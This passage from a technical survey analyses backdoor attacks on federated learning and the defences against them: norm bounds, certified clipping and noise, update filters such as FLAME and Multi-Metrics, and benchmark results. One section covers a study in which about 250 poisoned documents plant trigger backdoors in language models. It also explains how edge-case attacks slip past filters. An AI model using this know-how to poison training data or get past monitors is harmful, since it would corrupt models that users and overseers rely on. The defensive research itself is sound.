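### How small pushes accumulate

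An invented calculation shows why a limit on each update can stop one backdoor and only slow down another. Suppose that the model initially gives the right label of a target a lead of 10 points over the attacker's label. Each time the attacker takes part, the norm bound lets him reduce this lead by at most $a = 0.5$ points. In every round, honest training undoes a share $c$ of the damage so far. If the attacker takes part in every round, the damage after $t$ rounds is

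$$d_t = (1 - c)\,d_{t-1} + a = \frac{a}{c}\left(1 - (1 - c)^t\right).$$

The damage is at most $a/c$. The backdoor succeeds once the damage exceeds 10, so it can succeed only if $c$ is less than 5%.

For a common input, $c$ is large because many honest clients have similar, correctly labeled examples. For a rare input, $c$ is close to zero because honest clients change the model's answer only as a side effect of training on other examples. The table shows three cases. Its last column describes an attacker who faces no bound and does 15 points of damage in a single round.

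| Share undone per round | 0.5 points every round | 0.5 points every tenth round | 15 points once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (common) | Never succeeds; damage stays below 2 | Never succeeds | Gone after 2 rounds |
| 1% (rare) | Succeeds in round 23 | Never succeeds; damage stays below 5.3 | Gone after 41 rounds |
| 0.1% (very rare) | Succeeds in round 21 | Succeeds after about 220 rounds | Gone after 406 rounds |

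The pattern matches the experiments, although real training is more complex than a single number repaired at a constant rate. A tighter bound lowers $a$. With $a$ at 0.05 points per round, the attack on the input with a 1% repair rate would fail, and the attack on the very rare input would take 224 rounds instead of 21. If honest training repaired nothing, any bound above zero would only delay the attacker.

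The bound has the same effect on an honest client who is the only one with a certain kind of input. That client can also move the model by only 0.05 points at a time, and if other clients' updates undo 1% of that progress per round, the model may never learn to handle those inputs.

In a language model, each word has its own set of weights, so honest clients leave the weights for rare words alone. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) examined backdoors triggered by such words. Norm clipping disturbed the backdoor during training but hardly reduced its final success, unless the bound was so tight that it also harmed ordinary performance.

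### Why models have to learn from rare examples

Lycklama and colleagues connect their results to an argument by Vitaly Feldman in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Informally, a learning algorithm memorizes the label of a training example if the model gets that label right after training on the example but would be unlikely to get it right if the example had been missing. As a number, for example $i$ in a training set $S$, this is

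$$\Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \text{ after training on } S] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \text{ after training on } S \text{ without } i].$$

A typical photograph of a car scores close to zero, because the model can learn its label from the other photographs of cars. The only photograph of an unusual vehicle may score close to one.

Feldman argued that a model may need to memorize some training examples to come close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data. Suppose that 10% of all inputs come from 1,000 equally rare groups, and that the training set has 10,000 examples. Each rare group then has one training example on average, and about 368 groups have exactly one. These 368 groups will supply about 3.7% of future inputs. If the other data do not reveal their labels, a learner that memorizes the lone examples can get many of these inputs right, while a learner that ignores those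 examples will have to guess on all of them.

An attacker can exploit this by adding ten mislabelled examples from ten further groups. The learner then has 378 lone examples and cannot tell from the examples alone which ten are wrong. Memorising all of them still gives the best average accuracy, since it helps on 368 groups and does harm on ten. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups during training.

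If a defender lets the model learn from a few unusual examples, it can learn the attacker's labels too, but preventing such learning will make the model do worse on honest users' rare inputs. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that prevention could also make the model worse at handling new combinations of rare features, since memorizing rare examples may help with these.

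Feldman's theory concerns a learner that has only the examples to learn from, so it does not prove that every defence must fail. A defender might also check a suspicious label by hand or ask whether several independent clients agree on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

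The federated experiments also do not measure memorization as Feldman defined it, which would require retraining the model without individual examples. The tests with Swedish sevens and Southwest planes used images that the attacker had not trained on, so the model had learned something about the group and had not just stored individual pictures. This is compatible with Feldman's argument that memorizing an example is valuable because it helps with other members of its group. Memorization is therefore a plausible explanation of the results, but the experiments have not tested it directly.

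Adding noise can limit memorization, and Lycklama and colleagues expected it to make attacks on rare targets harder while somewhat reducing accuracy and fairness. In experiments on common text tasks, noise gave only partial protection. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, a norm bound reduced a backdoor's success on tweets to about 43%, and additional noise reduced it to about 35%. In a test on Reddit comments, each client added noise to its own update before sending it, and three backdoors still succeeded 45%, 43% and 55% of the time.

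### What norm bounds still prevent

Lycklama and colleagues still considered norm bounds useful. Without a bound, a compromised client can replace the whole model by taking part just once, and in a large federation the server will probably pick a compromised client eventually. With a bound, an attacker must take part in many rounds, and succeeds only on rare inputs unless they control a large share of the clients. The researchers considered this much harder to achieve in practice.

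The figures support them for very large systems. Their own attacker took part in every round, but in the 2020 digit experiments an attacker needed to take part in only one round in ten. Even at that rate, an attacker in a system of ten million phones would have to control about 33,000 of them.

The attacker has to return more often if the effects of his updates fade quickly. If a rare-input backdoor planted in a single round lasts for 200 rounds, the effects of smaller updates may also last long enough to add up. However, Lycklama and colleagues measured this persistence only for a large attack with no limit on update size, and the effects of small updates may fade at a different rate.

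The argument also depends on a large federation. If ten hospitals train a model together, the server will probably include all of them in every round. A single dishonest hospital then has the repeated access that an attacker among millions of phones would find hard to get.

Another reason to keep norm bounds is that a server can enforce them without seeing the updates. The system proposed in *RoFL* attaches a cryptographic proof to each hidden update to show that the update respects the bound.

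The proof requires a lot of computation and data transfer, though. For a model with about 262,000 weights, a client on a powerful machine needed 157 seconds to produce the proof and had to send 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without any cryptography. The overhead falls considerably if the server limits the largest change to any single weight instead of the norm, and checks only a random sample of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 model of similar size, this took about six times as much computing time as ordinary secure aggregation, and accuracy fell only from 86% to 85%. The largest model tested had 818,000 weights, so these tests don't show whether the method is practical for models thousands of times larger.

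### A certificate from clipping and noise

A defence that succeeds in an experiment may still fail against a better attack, so Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for a guarantee in *CRFL*. The server averages the client updates as usual, clips the whole global model so that its norm is at most $\rho$, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight before the next round. When the model is in use, the server makes many noisy copies of it (1,000 in the experiments) and returns the label that most of them predict.

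The guarantee applies to one input at a time. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the share of votes for the winning label and $p_B$ an upper bound on the share for the runner-up. For a single attacker, Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction is the same as it would have been without the attack if the change $\delta$ to each poisoned training example satisfies

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\sigma}{L\,k}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2\,C}}.$$

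Here $k$ measures the attacker's influence, which grows with his weight in the average, his scaling factor and the share of his data he poisons. The constant $L$ limits how much altering an example can change the training step, and $C$ describes how far later rounds have reduced the attack's effect.

A small change to the data can shift the model by only a limited amount, and the added noise makes the shifted and unshifted models hard to tell apart. If the two are similar enough and the vote was not close, the same label must win in both.

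Later rounds reduce the difference further, because the server clips the model and adds noise again each time. Every round multiplies $C$ by $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This factor is below one, so in theory the permitted change grows without limit as training continues. In practice, this matters only if the noise is very large. If $\rho$ is twice $\sigma$, the factor is about 0.954, and 100 rounds increase the permitted change tenfold. If $\rho$ is ten times $\sigma$, the factor differs from one by about $10^{-23}$, and no realistic amount of training makes a noticeable difference. Xie and colleagues also found that more rounds did not increase the largest change they could certify, which they attributed to numerical issues.

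### Does the certificate cover edge cases?

The general theorem can cover changes to both inputs and labels. However, the experiments used a value of $L$ derived for examples whose inputs change while their labels stay the same, so the certified results cover added patterns but not relabelling. Xie and colleagues write only that it is "possible" to apply their framework to edge-case attacks by treating the attack as a manipulation of the whole sample.

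An edge-case attacker replaces whole images, so he could easily exceed a limit that covers a small trigger. On a digit image with brightness values from 0 to 1, turning four black pixels white is a change of length 2. Replacing the image with one that differs by 0.3 at each of its 784 pixels is a change of length 8.4, before counting the new label.

Rare inputs most need protection, but they may also get weaker guarantees because the noisy copies are more likely to give them different labels. When the top two labels get 70% and 10% of the votes, the permitted change is about 7.5 times as large as when they get 50% and 40%.

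The proof makes two further assumptions that fit edge-case attacks poorly. First, it assumes that all the attackers strike in the same round and behave honestly afterwards, but the attacks that survive norm bounds are repeated. Xie and colleagues suggest that one could analyse each attack period separately. Second, it assumes a convex loss function, which rules out the neural networks in the edge-case experiments. Their tests used logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, on digits and loan data.

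CRFL's guarantee holds only for a restricted problem, which does not include edge-case attacks as Wang and colleagues carried them out. Its noise might weaken an edge-case backdoor in a neural network even where the proof does not apply. But *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against newer trigger-based attacks and found that enough noise to cover the backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy.

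### A fixed number of poisoned documents

As in federated learning, a language model's training data can contain a small amount of bad data among a large amount of good data, because attackers can contribute to the huge collections of public text used for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether adding more clean text makes such an attack harder. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models were also trained on more clean data. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount.

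The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They trained 72 models in total, varying the amount of clean text and running each set-up three times.

The attack did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, about 20 times as much, yet the effect was similar. The researchers measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They considered a rise of 50 enough for a successful attack, and the rise at the end of training exceeded 200 in all the models.

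Souly and colleagues found similar results in further tests. They continued the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned a finished model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

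These results fit the calculation with small pushes. If clean data never corrects the model's response to the trigger, the attacker needs a certain number of pushes, almost regardless of how much other training takes place between them. However, when the researchers trained the German-switching model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

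The study used a trigger phrase, which can be absent from even a very large collection of clean text, so it does not show that 250 documents would plant an edge-case backdoor. Edge-case backdoors target natural phrases, which are rare but do occur in clean text, and a larger collection contains more clean examples of them. Suppose a phrase occurs once in every billion tokens of clean text. The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 12 billion tokens, which would include about 12 clean examples, so 250 poisoned documents would outnumber them by about 20 to one. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, which would include about 260 clean examples, slightly more than the number of poisoned documents.

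For natural inputs, the attacker's advantage probably depends on the number of honest examples as well as the number of poisoned ones. A constant number of poisoned documents might suffice for phrases that are rare in even the largest collections, but not for phrases that appear more often as the data grow. The study also did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that language models receive before release, so it measures how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor but not how likely users are to encounter one.

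## Defences that compare clients' updates, 2017 to 2026

A norm bound applies the same limit to every client without trying to identify the attacker. Krum, a defence from 2017, instead ignores updates that lie far from the rest, and researchers have since built many defences on this idea. These defences usually rely on poisoned updates looking different from honest ones, which is doubtful when the attacker targets rare inputs.

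### When honest updates look different too

A filter that removes outlying updates works if the attacker's update is far from the honest ones and the honest ones are close together. Both conditions can fail in an edge-case attack. The attacker also trains on ordinary examples, so much of his update may resemble the honest ones. Honest clients with unusual data may send updates that are far from the rest, as the clients that Krum never selected in the 2020 experiments probably did.

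Suppose, as an invented example, that eight of ten clients hold ordinary photographs and their updates point within 20 degrees of a common direction. The ninth client is also honest, but it has many correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes as well, and its update points 50 degrees from that direction. The tenth is the attacker, who has many ordinary photographs along with photographs of the same planes labelled as trucks, and his update points 35 degrees away. Any cut-off that excludes the attacker also excludes the ninth client. The server can tell from the angles which clients have unusual data, but to tell whose labels are wrong it would need correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, which only the ninth client has.

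Defences also differ in what they assume about honest clients. FoolsGold (2018) relies on attackers' updates resembling one another, because the attackers share a goal, while honest updates vary. Adaptive Federated Averaging (2019) works well when honest models all lie at similar distances from the global model. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) tested both against a backdoor trained so that the attacker's model stays close to ordinary ones. On Reddit text, where each user writes differently, FoolsGold reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, while Adaptive Federated Averaging left it at 100%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which the researchers had divided among clients at random, Adaptive Federated Averaging reduced the success rate from 82% to zero, while with FoolsGold it rose to 100%. A filter's success can therefore depend as much on how honest clients' data vary as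 on the attack.

### FLAME: filtering, clipping and noise

Nguyen and colleagues accepted that no filter would catch every attacker, because an attacker controls how far his update deviates from the others. In FLAME, which they first posted in 2021 and published in 2022, the filter only has to remove the updates that would do the most damage. Clipping and noise are meant to deal with the rest. In each round, the server takes three steps:

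1. It measures the angle between every pair of clients' models and looks for a dense group that contains more than half of the clients. It excludes every client outside this group.
2. It calculates the median norm $S_t$ of all the updates, including the excluded ones, and shrinks any accepted update that is larger.
3. It averages the accepted updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S_t$ to every weight.

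Requiring a majority group protects against attackers who plant several different backdoors at once. A filter that always sorts clients into two groups might group some attackers with the honest clients. A bound based on the median update norm falls as the honest updates shrink, as in the experiments of Lycklama and colleagues. Attackers who control fewer than half of the clients cannot push the median outside the range of honest norms.

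The paper gives a theorem for the noise, based on differential privacy. Under differential privacy with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus the small amount $\delta$. The noise factor is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln \frac{1.25}{\delta}},$$

and Nguyen and colleagues call a model with this much noise "backdoor-free". For images, however, they set $\varepsilon$ to 3,705. Since $e^{3705}$ is about $10^{1609}$, a backdoor that is practically impossible with honest data could become almost certain with poisoned data without violating the definition. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful at this setting. Its supporting argument about which updates need most noise also covers only linear models, so the case for FLAME rests on experiments.

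One of these experiments tested whether the three steps work better together. The task was to recognise malicious traffic from household devices, and 40 of 100 clients were attackers. Noise alone eliminated the backdoors only at a standard deviation of 0.10, which reduced main-task accuracy to 54.2%. With filtering and clipping in place, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%. This is good evidence for combining defences that work in different ways, at least on this task. The settings also matter. On CIFAR-10, a simpler filter with a fixed clipping bound and fixed noise still let the attack succeed 51.9% of the time, compared with 0% for FLAME.

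In a test on CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced the success rate of an edge-case attack from 42.8% to 4.0%. Main-task accuracy also fell, from 84.3% to 79.3%, which amounts to 500 more mistakes on the dataset's 10,000 test images. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which describes the effect on ordinary performance as negligible.

The only figures the researchers give on honest clients that FLAME excluded come from tests of a different attack. On CIFAR-10, 23.8% of the excluded clients were attackers and the rest were honest. The researchers call the 23.8% a "true positive rate", but this quantity is usually called precision. Their set-up had 100 clients, 20 of them attackers. If all of them took part and FLAME accepted only 51, the minimum, it excluded about 37 honest clients and 12 attackers. On Reddit, it excluded every attacker, but also about 3.5 honest clients for each one. The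 researchers do not describe these honest clients' data. Those with unusual data were probably more likely to be excluded, since the filter excludes clients outside the dense group.

FLAME also requires access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Nguyen and colleagues designed a private version in which each client splits its update between two servers that must not collude. The servers compare the updates without either server seeing one. For the largest model, with 100 clients, this took about six hours per round. The researchers considered the delay acceptable for mobile phones, which are often offline anyway.

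### Multi-Metrics: three distances in one score

An attacker who knows that a server measures one kind of distance can try to keep that distance small. *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines three measures. For each client, the server calculates the Euclidean distance between the client's model and the global one, the cosine of the angle between them, and the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the weights.

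Manhattan distance can separate updates that have the same Euclidean norm. Suppose one update changes a single weight by 1, and another changes 100 weights by 0.1 each. Both have a Euclidean norm of 1, so a bound on that norm cannot separate them, but their Manhattan distances are 1 and 10.

The server then calculates how much each client's three values differ from those of all the other clients. This gives a list of three totals, $x'_i$, for client $i$, which the server turns into a single score:

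$$\delta_i = \sqrt{x_i'^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} x'_i}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the totals in that round. Its inverse puts the three distances on a common scale and avoids double-counting when two of them are correlated. The server removes a fixed share of the clients, those with the highest scores, and averages the remaining clients' updates.

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using Manhattan distance. In a space with many dimensions, the nearest and farthest points tend to be almost equally far away, which makes distances less informative. They prove that the gap between the largest and smallest distance grows faster for Manhattan distance than for Euclidean distance, by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. But typical Manhattan distances are also larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so relative to the distances, both gaps shrink at the same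 rate, and only constant factors can favour one measure. The score also removes differences of scale, so a larger absolute gap would not help it, and the case for Manhattan distance has to come from experiments.

Tests of Multi-Metrics used the projected edge-case attack, in which the attacker keeps their model within a set distance of the global one. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 55.1% of the time without a defence and 3.1% of the time with Multi-Metrics. Main-task accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.1% to 86.9%. On handwritten digits, the attack's success rate fell from 96% to zero.

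The researchers then removed parts of the score. With any single distance, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was between 54% and 67%, so the filter did little or even helped the attacker. Combining Manhattan distance with the cosine reduced the rate to 6.6%, but the other two pairs left it above 63%. Using all three distances with simpler scaling gave 62.2%. These results support the claim about Manhattan distance but also suggest that the defence is fragile. The attackers apparently fall close to the cut-off, on either side, so a modest change to the score can move them across it.

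A server that removes a fixed share of clients every round also removes honest ones whenever attackers make up a smaller share. In a round without attackers, it removes only honest clients, those whose updates score as most unusual. The good main-task accuracy does not rule out harm to such clients, because CIFAR-10's test set has no Southwest planes and so cannot measure accuracy on them.

### FreqFed: comparing slow waves

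FreqFed, which Fereidooni and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares the clients after rewriting their weights. Any list of numbers can be written as a sum of cosine waves. The discrete cosine transform calculates how much of each wave the list $w_1, \dots, w_n$ contains:

$$G_k = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \cos\frac{(2j-1)\,\pi k}{2n}$$

Waves with larger values of $k$ change faster along the list. FreqFed keeps the slow waves, where most of the energy in a network's weights tends to lie, and treats the fast ones as noise. It then groups clients by the angles between their remaining values, using the same clustering method as FLAME.

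*TASER* (Huang and Yang, 2026) argues that FreqFed should gain little over FLAME, because FreqFed's transform preserves distances and angles. That would be true if FreqFed kept all the waves, but it discards some, and this can change which clients look alike. *TASER* does not compare the two defences experimentally, so the question remains open.

The frequencies also depend on the order in which the weights are listed. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights and therefore its frequencies, but not the network's outputs. The server can still compare frequencies across clients in one federation because they all use the same order. However, a low frequency has no fixed meaning from one model to another.

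### FAROS: exaggerating the differences

*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on Scope, a 2025 defence that exaggerates the differences between updates before comparing them. The server normalises each client's update, then raises the absolute value of every number in the update to a power $\varphi$ and keeps the sign.

For example, two updates that change only two weights, by (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), point about 37 degrees apart. Squaring the numbers gives (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), which are about 62 degrees apart. If the second update came from an attacker, squaring would make the attacker easier to find, but an honest client whose rare photographs mainly affect the second weight would stand out just as much.

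Scope uses the same power in every round. In FAROS, the power depends on how varied the updates are:

$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\, e^{-k D_t}$$

Here $D_t$ is the variance of the updates' cosine distances from their average, and $k$ sets how quickly the power falls as $D_t$ grows. Hu and colleagues treat very similar updates as a sign of a well-hidden attack, so the server strongly exaggerates the differences between them. Updates that vary a lot may come from a cruder attack or from unusual data, so the server exaggerates less to avoid excluding honest clients. The variance alone does not identify the cause, and updates may also be similar because nobody is attacking.

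The server next picks a core of clients whose updates are closest to all the others and averages those updates. Scope had started from a single client, and a bad choice could skew the whole comparison. FAROS accepts a fixed number of clients, those nearest to the core's average. Like Multi-Metrics, it therefore excludes some honest clients even when there is no attack.

Hu and colleagues simulated 200 clients, with 20 in each round. In their main table, FAROS reduced the success rate of the projected edge-case attack from 63.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.4% to 3.8% on digits. The text gives the final rates as 4.67% and 5.78%, both exactly two points higher than in the table. The attack mostly failed on either set of figures, but the claimed improvement over Scope is uncertain. The attack success rate against Scope was 5.1% in this CIFAR-10 test and 6.0% in another test in the same paper,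 a difference about as large as some of the gains claimed for FAROS. For digits, the rate against Scope is 16.12% in the table but 6.12% in the text.

Neither of the two new parts helped on its own. In the second CIFAR-10 test, the attack succeeded 8.2% of the time with only the adjustable power and 6.9% with only the core group, compared with 6.0% for Scope and 4.4% for the complete method. This is weak evidence that the parts work together, because the differences are only a few points and there is no measure of variation between runs.

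### TASER: keeping only what helps the local task

Huang and Yang designed TASER for swarms of drones that train a model without a central server. Each drone exchanges updates only with its neighbours, so no one can compare all the clients' updates. TASER therefore has each drone use only the parts of any update that matter for its own task, rather than trying to identify attackers.

The drone applies the cosine transform to the changes suggested by several small batches of its own data. In the simplest form of the method, it gives wave $k$ the score

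$$\sum_b G_{b,k}^2 + \Big|\sum_b G_{b,k}\Big|,$$

where $G_{b,k}$ is the amount of the wave in batch $b$. The first term is large if the wave is strong, and the second if the batches agree on its direction. For example, values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give a score of 0.72, while 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2 give only 0.32. The drone then requests the highest-scoring waves from its neighbours, combines what they send, and converts the result back into a change to its model. This also saves bandwidth, because the neighbours send only a fraction of their updates.

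The method is based on a pattern that Huang and Yang found when they compared 50 honest and 50 malicious clients over 400 rounds. Malicious updates designed to resemble honest ones had more of their energy concentrated in a band of middle frequencies. They suggest that such attackers copy honest clients at low frequencies and avoid high ones, which would attract attention, so the backdoor ends up in between. The attack in that comparison adds an optimised trigger to its inputs, so it is unclear whether edge-case backdoor updates have the same pattern.

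Keeping fewer waves weakens both the backdoor and the model. In a test on CIFAR-10 with the same trigger-based attack, having drones keep 10% of the waves reduced the attack's success rate to about 15% and lowered accuracy by no more than 5%. The backdoor partly survived when drones kept 30%, and the model's accuracy collapsed when they kept 5%. Huang and Yang recommend keeping between 10% and 20%.

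A drone that has never seen a rare kind of object will probably give low scores to the waves that help recognise it. The drone would then discard what an honest neighbour had learned about that object, along with any backdoor. TASER does not label the neighbour an attacker, but it may still keep the neighbour's unusual data from influencing other models.

For the edge-case comparison, Huang and Yang trained for 100 rounds with 200 clients, 20% of them malicious. TASER kept the attack's success rate below 20% on both photographs and handwriting. However, they say that the attack relies on rare examples but also that the poisoned data contained a fixed trigger pattern, which an edge-case attack does not use. The test was also short compared with the 2020 attacks on CIFAR-10, which ran for 500 rounds and gained strength slowly.

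### The results side by side

The table gives the percentage of target inputs that received the attacker's label and the percentage accuracy on the main task, each without and then with the defence. The first test listed for each defence comes from the researchers who proposed it.

| Defence and test | Data | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, own test | CIFAR-10 | 42.8 → 4.0 | 84.3 → 79.3 |
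| FLAME, in the Multi-Metrics paper | CIFAR-10 | 55.1 → 5.1 | 87.1 → 81.4 |
| FLAME, in the Multi-Metrics paper | Digits | 96.0 → 13.0 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| FLAME, in the BackFed benchmark | CIFAR-10 | 46.6 → 58.0 | – |
| Multi-Metrics, own test | CIFAR-10 | 55.1 → 3.1 | 87.1 → 86.9 |
| Multi-Metrics, own test | Digits | 96.0 → 0.0 | 99.4 → 99.6 |
| FAROS, own test | CIFAR-10 | 63.7 → 2.7 (text: 4.7) | 88.2 → 85.9 |
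| FAROS, own test | Digits | 88.4 → 3.8 (text: 5.8) | 99.1 → 98.8 |
| TASER, own test | CIFAR-10 | below 20 | about 5 points lower |
| TASER, own test | Letters and digits | below 20 | almost unchanged |

Only results from the same paper and dataset are directly comparable. The CIFAR-10 tests of Multi-Metrics, FAROS and TASER all used the VGG-9 network, while FLAME's used a version of ResNet-18. The studies also differ in how unevenly they divided the data, how many clients took part and how long training lasted. TASER's handwriting test had 62 classes, while the digit tests had ten.

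Results for older defences show how much these choices matter. With weak noise as the defence, the edge-case attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 53.1% in the Multi-Metrics paper and 15.8% in the FAROS paper. With Multi-Krum, its success rate on digits was 84% in the first paper and 30% in the second. Since these results differ by 37 and 54 points, a one-point gap between Multi-Metrics and FAROS doesn't show which is better.

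Small differences within one paper may not mean much either. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 3.06% against Multi-Metrics and 5.12% against FLAME. The 2020 attack had 196 Southwest test images, and these rates match exactly 6 and about 10 of them. If Huang and colleagues used that test set, the two defences differ by about four images, which could be four rotated copies of one photograph. The difference in main-task accuracy, 86.9% for Multi-Metrics and 81.4% for FLAME, is better evidence in favour of Multi-Metrics.

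### What happened when others tested the defences

Dao and colleagues include the edge-case attack in their BackFed benchmark and give results for FLAME and several older defences, but not for Multi-Metrics, FreqFed, FAROS or TASER. In their main tests, the attacker controlled 10% of the clients, and the server selected clients at random. They trained the model without attackers until it converged, then let it adjust to the defence. They then ran the attack for 300 rounds and averaged the success rates over the last 30.

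On CIFAR-10, FLAME raised the edge-case attack's success rate from 46.6% to 58.0%. Only 2.6% of the clients it rejected were attackers, and it caught 7.0% of the attackers who took part. With ten attackers among 100 clients and ten clients per round, a round with any attackers has about 1.5 of them on average, so if FLAME had rejected clients at random, about 15% of those rejected would have been attackers. The reported figures imply that it rejected roughly four clients in such rounds and was more than six times as likely to reject an honest client as an attacker. In rounds without attackers, it flagged 39.3% of the updates.

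This result contradicts FLAME, which reported an attack success rate of 4.0%. Multi-Metrics, whose researchers had no stake in FLAME's success, reported a similar rate of 5.1%, so FLAME does seem to work in some settings. The benchmark differs from the other tests in several ways, including how the server selects attackers and the period of training without them. Dao and colleagues did not vary these one at a time for FLAME's edge-case test, so it is unclear which caused the failure.

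The benchmark also shows that edge-case attacks can be harder to detect than attacks with a trigger. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each client is one writer, FLAME caught 69.4% of the attackers who used a fixed pixel pattern but only 7.0% of those who used edge cases. For DeepSight, a filter that inspects the submitted models more closely, the figures were 93.7% and 56.7%. Not every filter did worse on edge cases, but none of the six caught more than 57% of the edge-case attackers on this dataset.

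The ranking of the filters depended heavily on the dataset. Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of attackers in each round, which a real server would not know. In the edge-case test on CIFAR-10, 83.5% of the clients Multi-Krum rejected were attackers, the highest precision of any filter, but the attack still succeeded 35.4% of the time. On FEMNIST, its precision was 2.1%, compared with about 10% for rejecting clients at random. DeepSight's precision was 5.4% on CIFAR-10 but 38.0% on FEMNIST, the highest there.

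Krum gave inconsistent results too. In the Multi-Metrics paper, it failed on photographs, where edge-case attacks succeeded 59.2% of the time, and worked fairly well on digits, where they succeeded 12% of the time. In the benchmark, it did better on photographs, where the attack success rate was 32.5%, but failed on handwriting, where the rate was 96.5%, higher than with no defence. One possible reason is that the benchmark's handwriting comes from real writers, whose styles differ. The Multi-Metrics paper divided its digits among clients artificially, so honest clients' updates may have differed mainly because each client had more of some digits than others.

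A low attack success rate can also be misleading on its own. The best result against edge cases on FEMNIST came from the robust learning rate, which reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction. It reduced the attack's success rate from 91.6% to zero, but in training without attackers it reduced the model's accuracy from 74.8% to 27.9%. On CIFAR-10, the edge-case attack's success rate against this defence averaged only 2.8% but reached 100% at some point during the experiment.

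Such peaks in the backdoor's success rate matter because a filter makes a new decision in every round and can fail in any of them. Huang and Yang included Multi-Metrics and FreqFed in their tests of TASER. Multi-Metrics performed well on CIFAR-10 most of the time, but the backdoor's success rate jumped when attackers got past the filter. FreqFed did much better overall but had the same problem when it chose a group that contained many attackers. Huang and Yang had an interest in showing the weaknesses of rival methods, but one would expect such jumps from a filter that depends on a narrow cut-off. If the server releases the model just after a jump, users get a backdoored model even if the average success rate over earlier rounds was low.

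### Attackers who know the defence

None of these studies shows that a defence holds against an edge-case attacker who designs the attack to defeat it. FLAME comes closest, because Nguyen and colleagues tested it against several attacks that took its design into account. They ran these tests on network traffic from household devices, not on rare photographs, and the attacker's aim was to make the model accept malicious traffic as normal.

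In the most informative of these tests, 80 of 200 clients were attackers who adjusted their training to get past the filter. The reported rates imply that FLAME accepted about 112 clients, including about 75 attackers, so the filter raised the attackers' share from 40% to two-thirds. The backdoor worked every time when FLAME used only the filter, but never when it also clipped the updates and added noise.

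This supports FLAME's design, since two parts of the defence made up for the complete failure of the third. But the result may not carry over to edge cases, because it relied on stronger noise. The researchers set the noise at 1% of the median update norm for household devices, compared with 0.1% for images and text, including the edge-case photographs. Using 1% noise on the photographs might stop more attacks, but FLAME had already lost five points of accuracy there at 0.1%.

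Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the server's defence, but the four attacks in their main comparison all came from earlier papers, so none was designed to defeat the combined score. The projected attack, from 2020, limits only Euclidean distance, so the result against it shows that measuring additional distances helps against an attacker who ignores them. Hu and colleagues designed FAROS for attackers who change their behaviour over time, but tested it with three existing attacks. The attacks used to test TASER were not designed to evade its frequency scores either.

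Dao and colleagues tested two stronger attacks, which optimise a trigger during training. On CIFAR-10, one of them succeeded 100% of the time against all six filters. These results are weak evidence about edge-case attacks, because the optimised trigger already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker submitted any poisoned updates, and a filter on updates cannot prevent that. An edge-case attacker cannot alter the inputs, so he depends on getting his updates accepted.

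## Detection with out-of-distribution data, 2024 to 2025

Servers that filter updates by size or direction often misjudge clients when the honest ones hold very different data. In *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024), the server instead plants a marker in the global model before each round, a set of odd outputs for images unrelated to the task. When the clients return their models, the server checks how their training has affected those outputs.

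### A marker that backdoors preserve

The server cannot see the clients' data, but it can easily obtain out-of-distribution images, such as handwritten digits for a model that classifies photographs. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, describe how BackdoorIndicator uses them:

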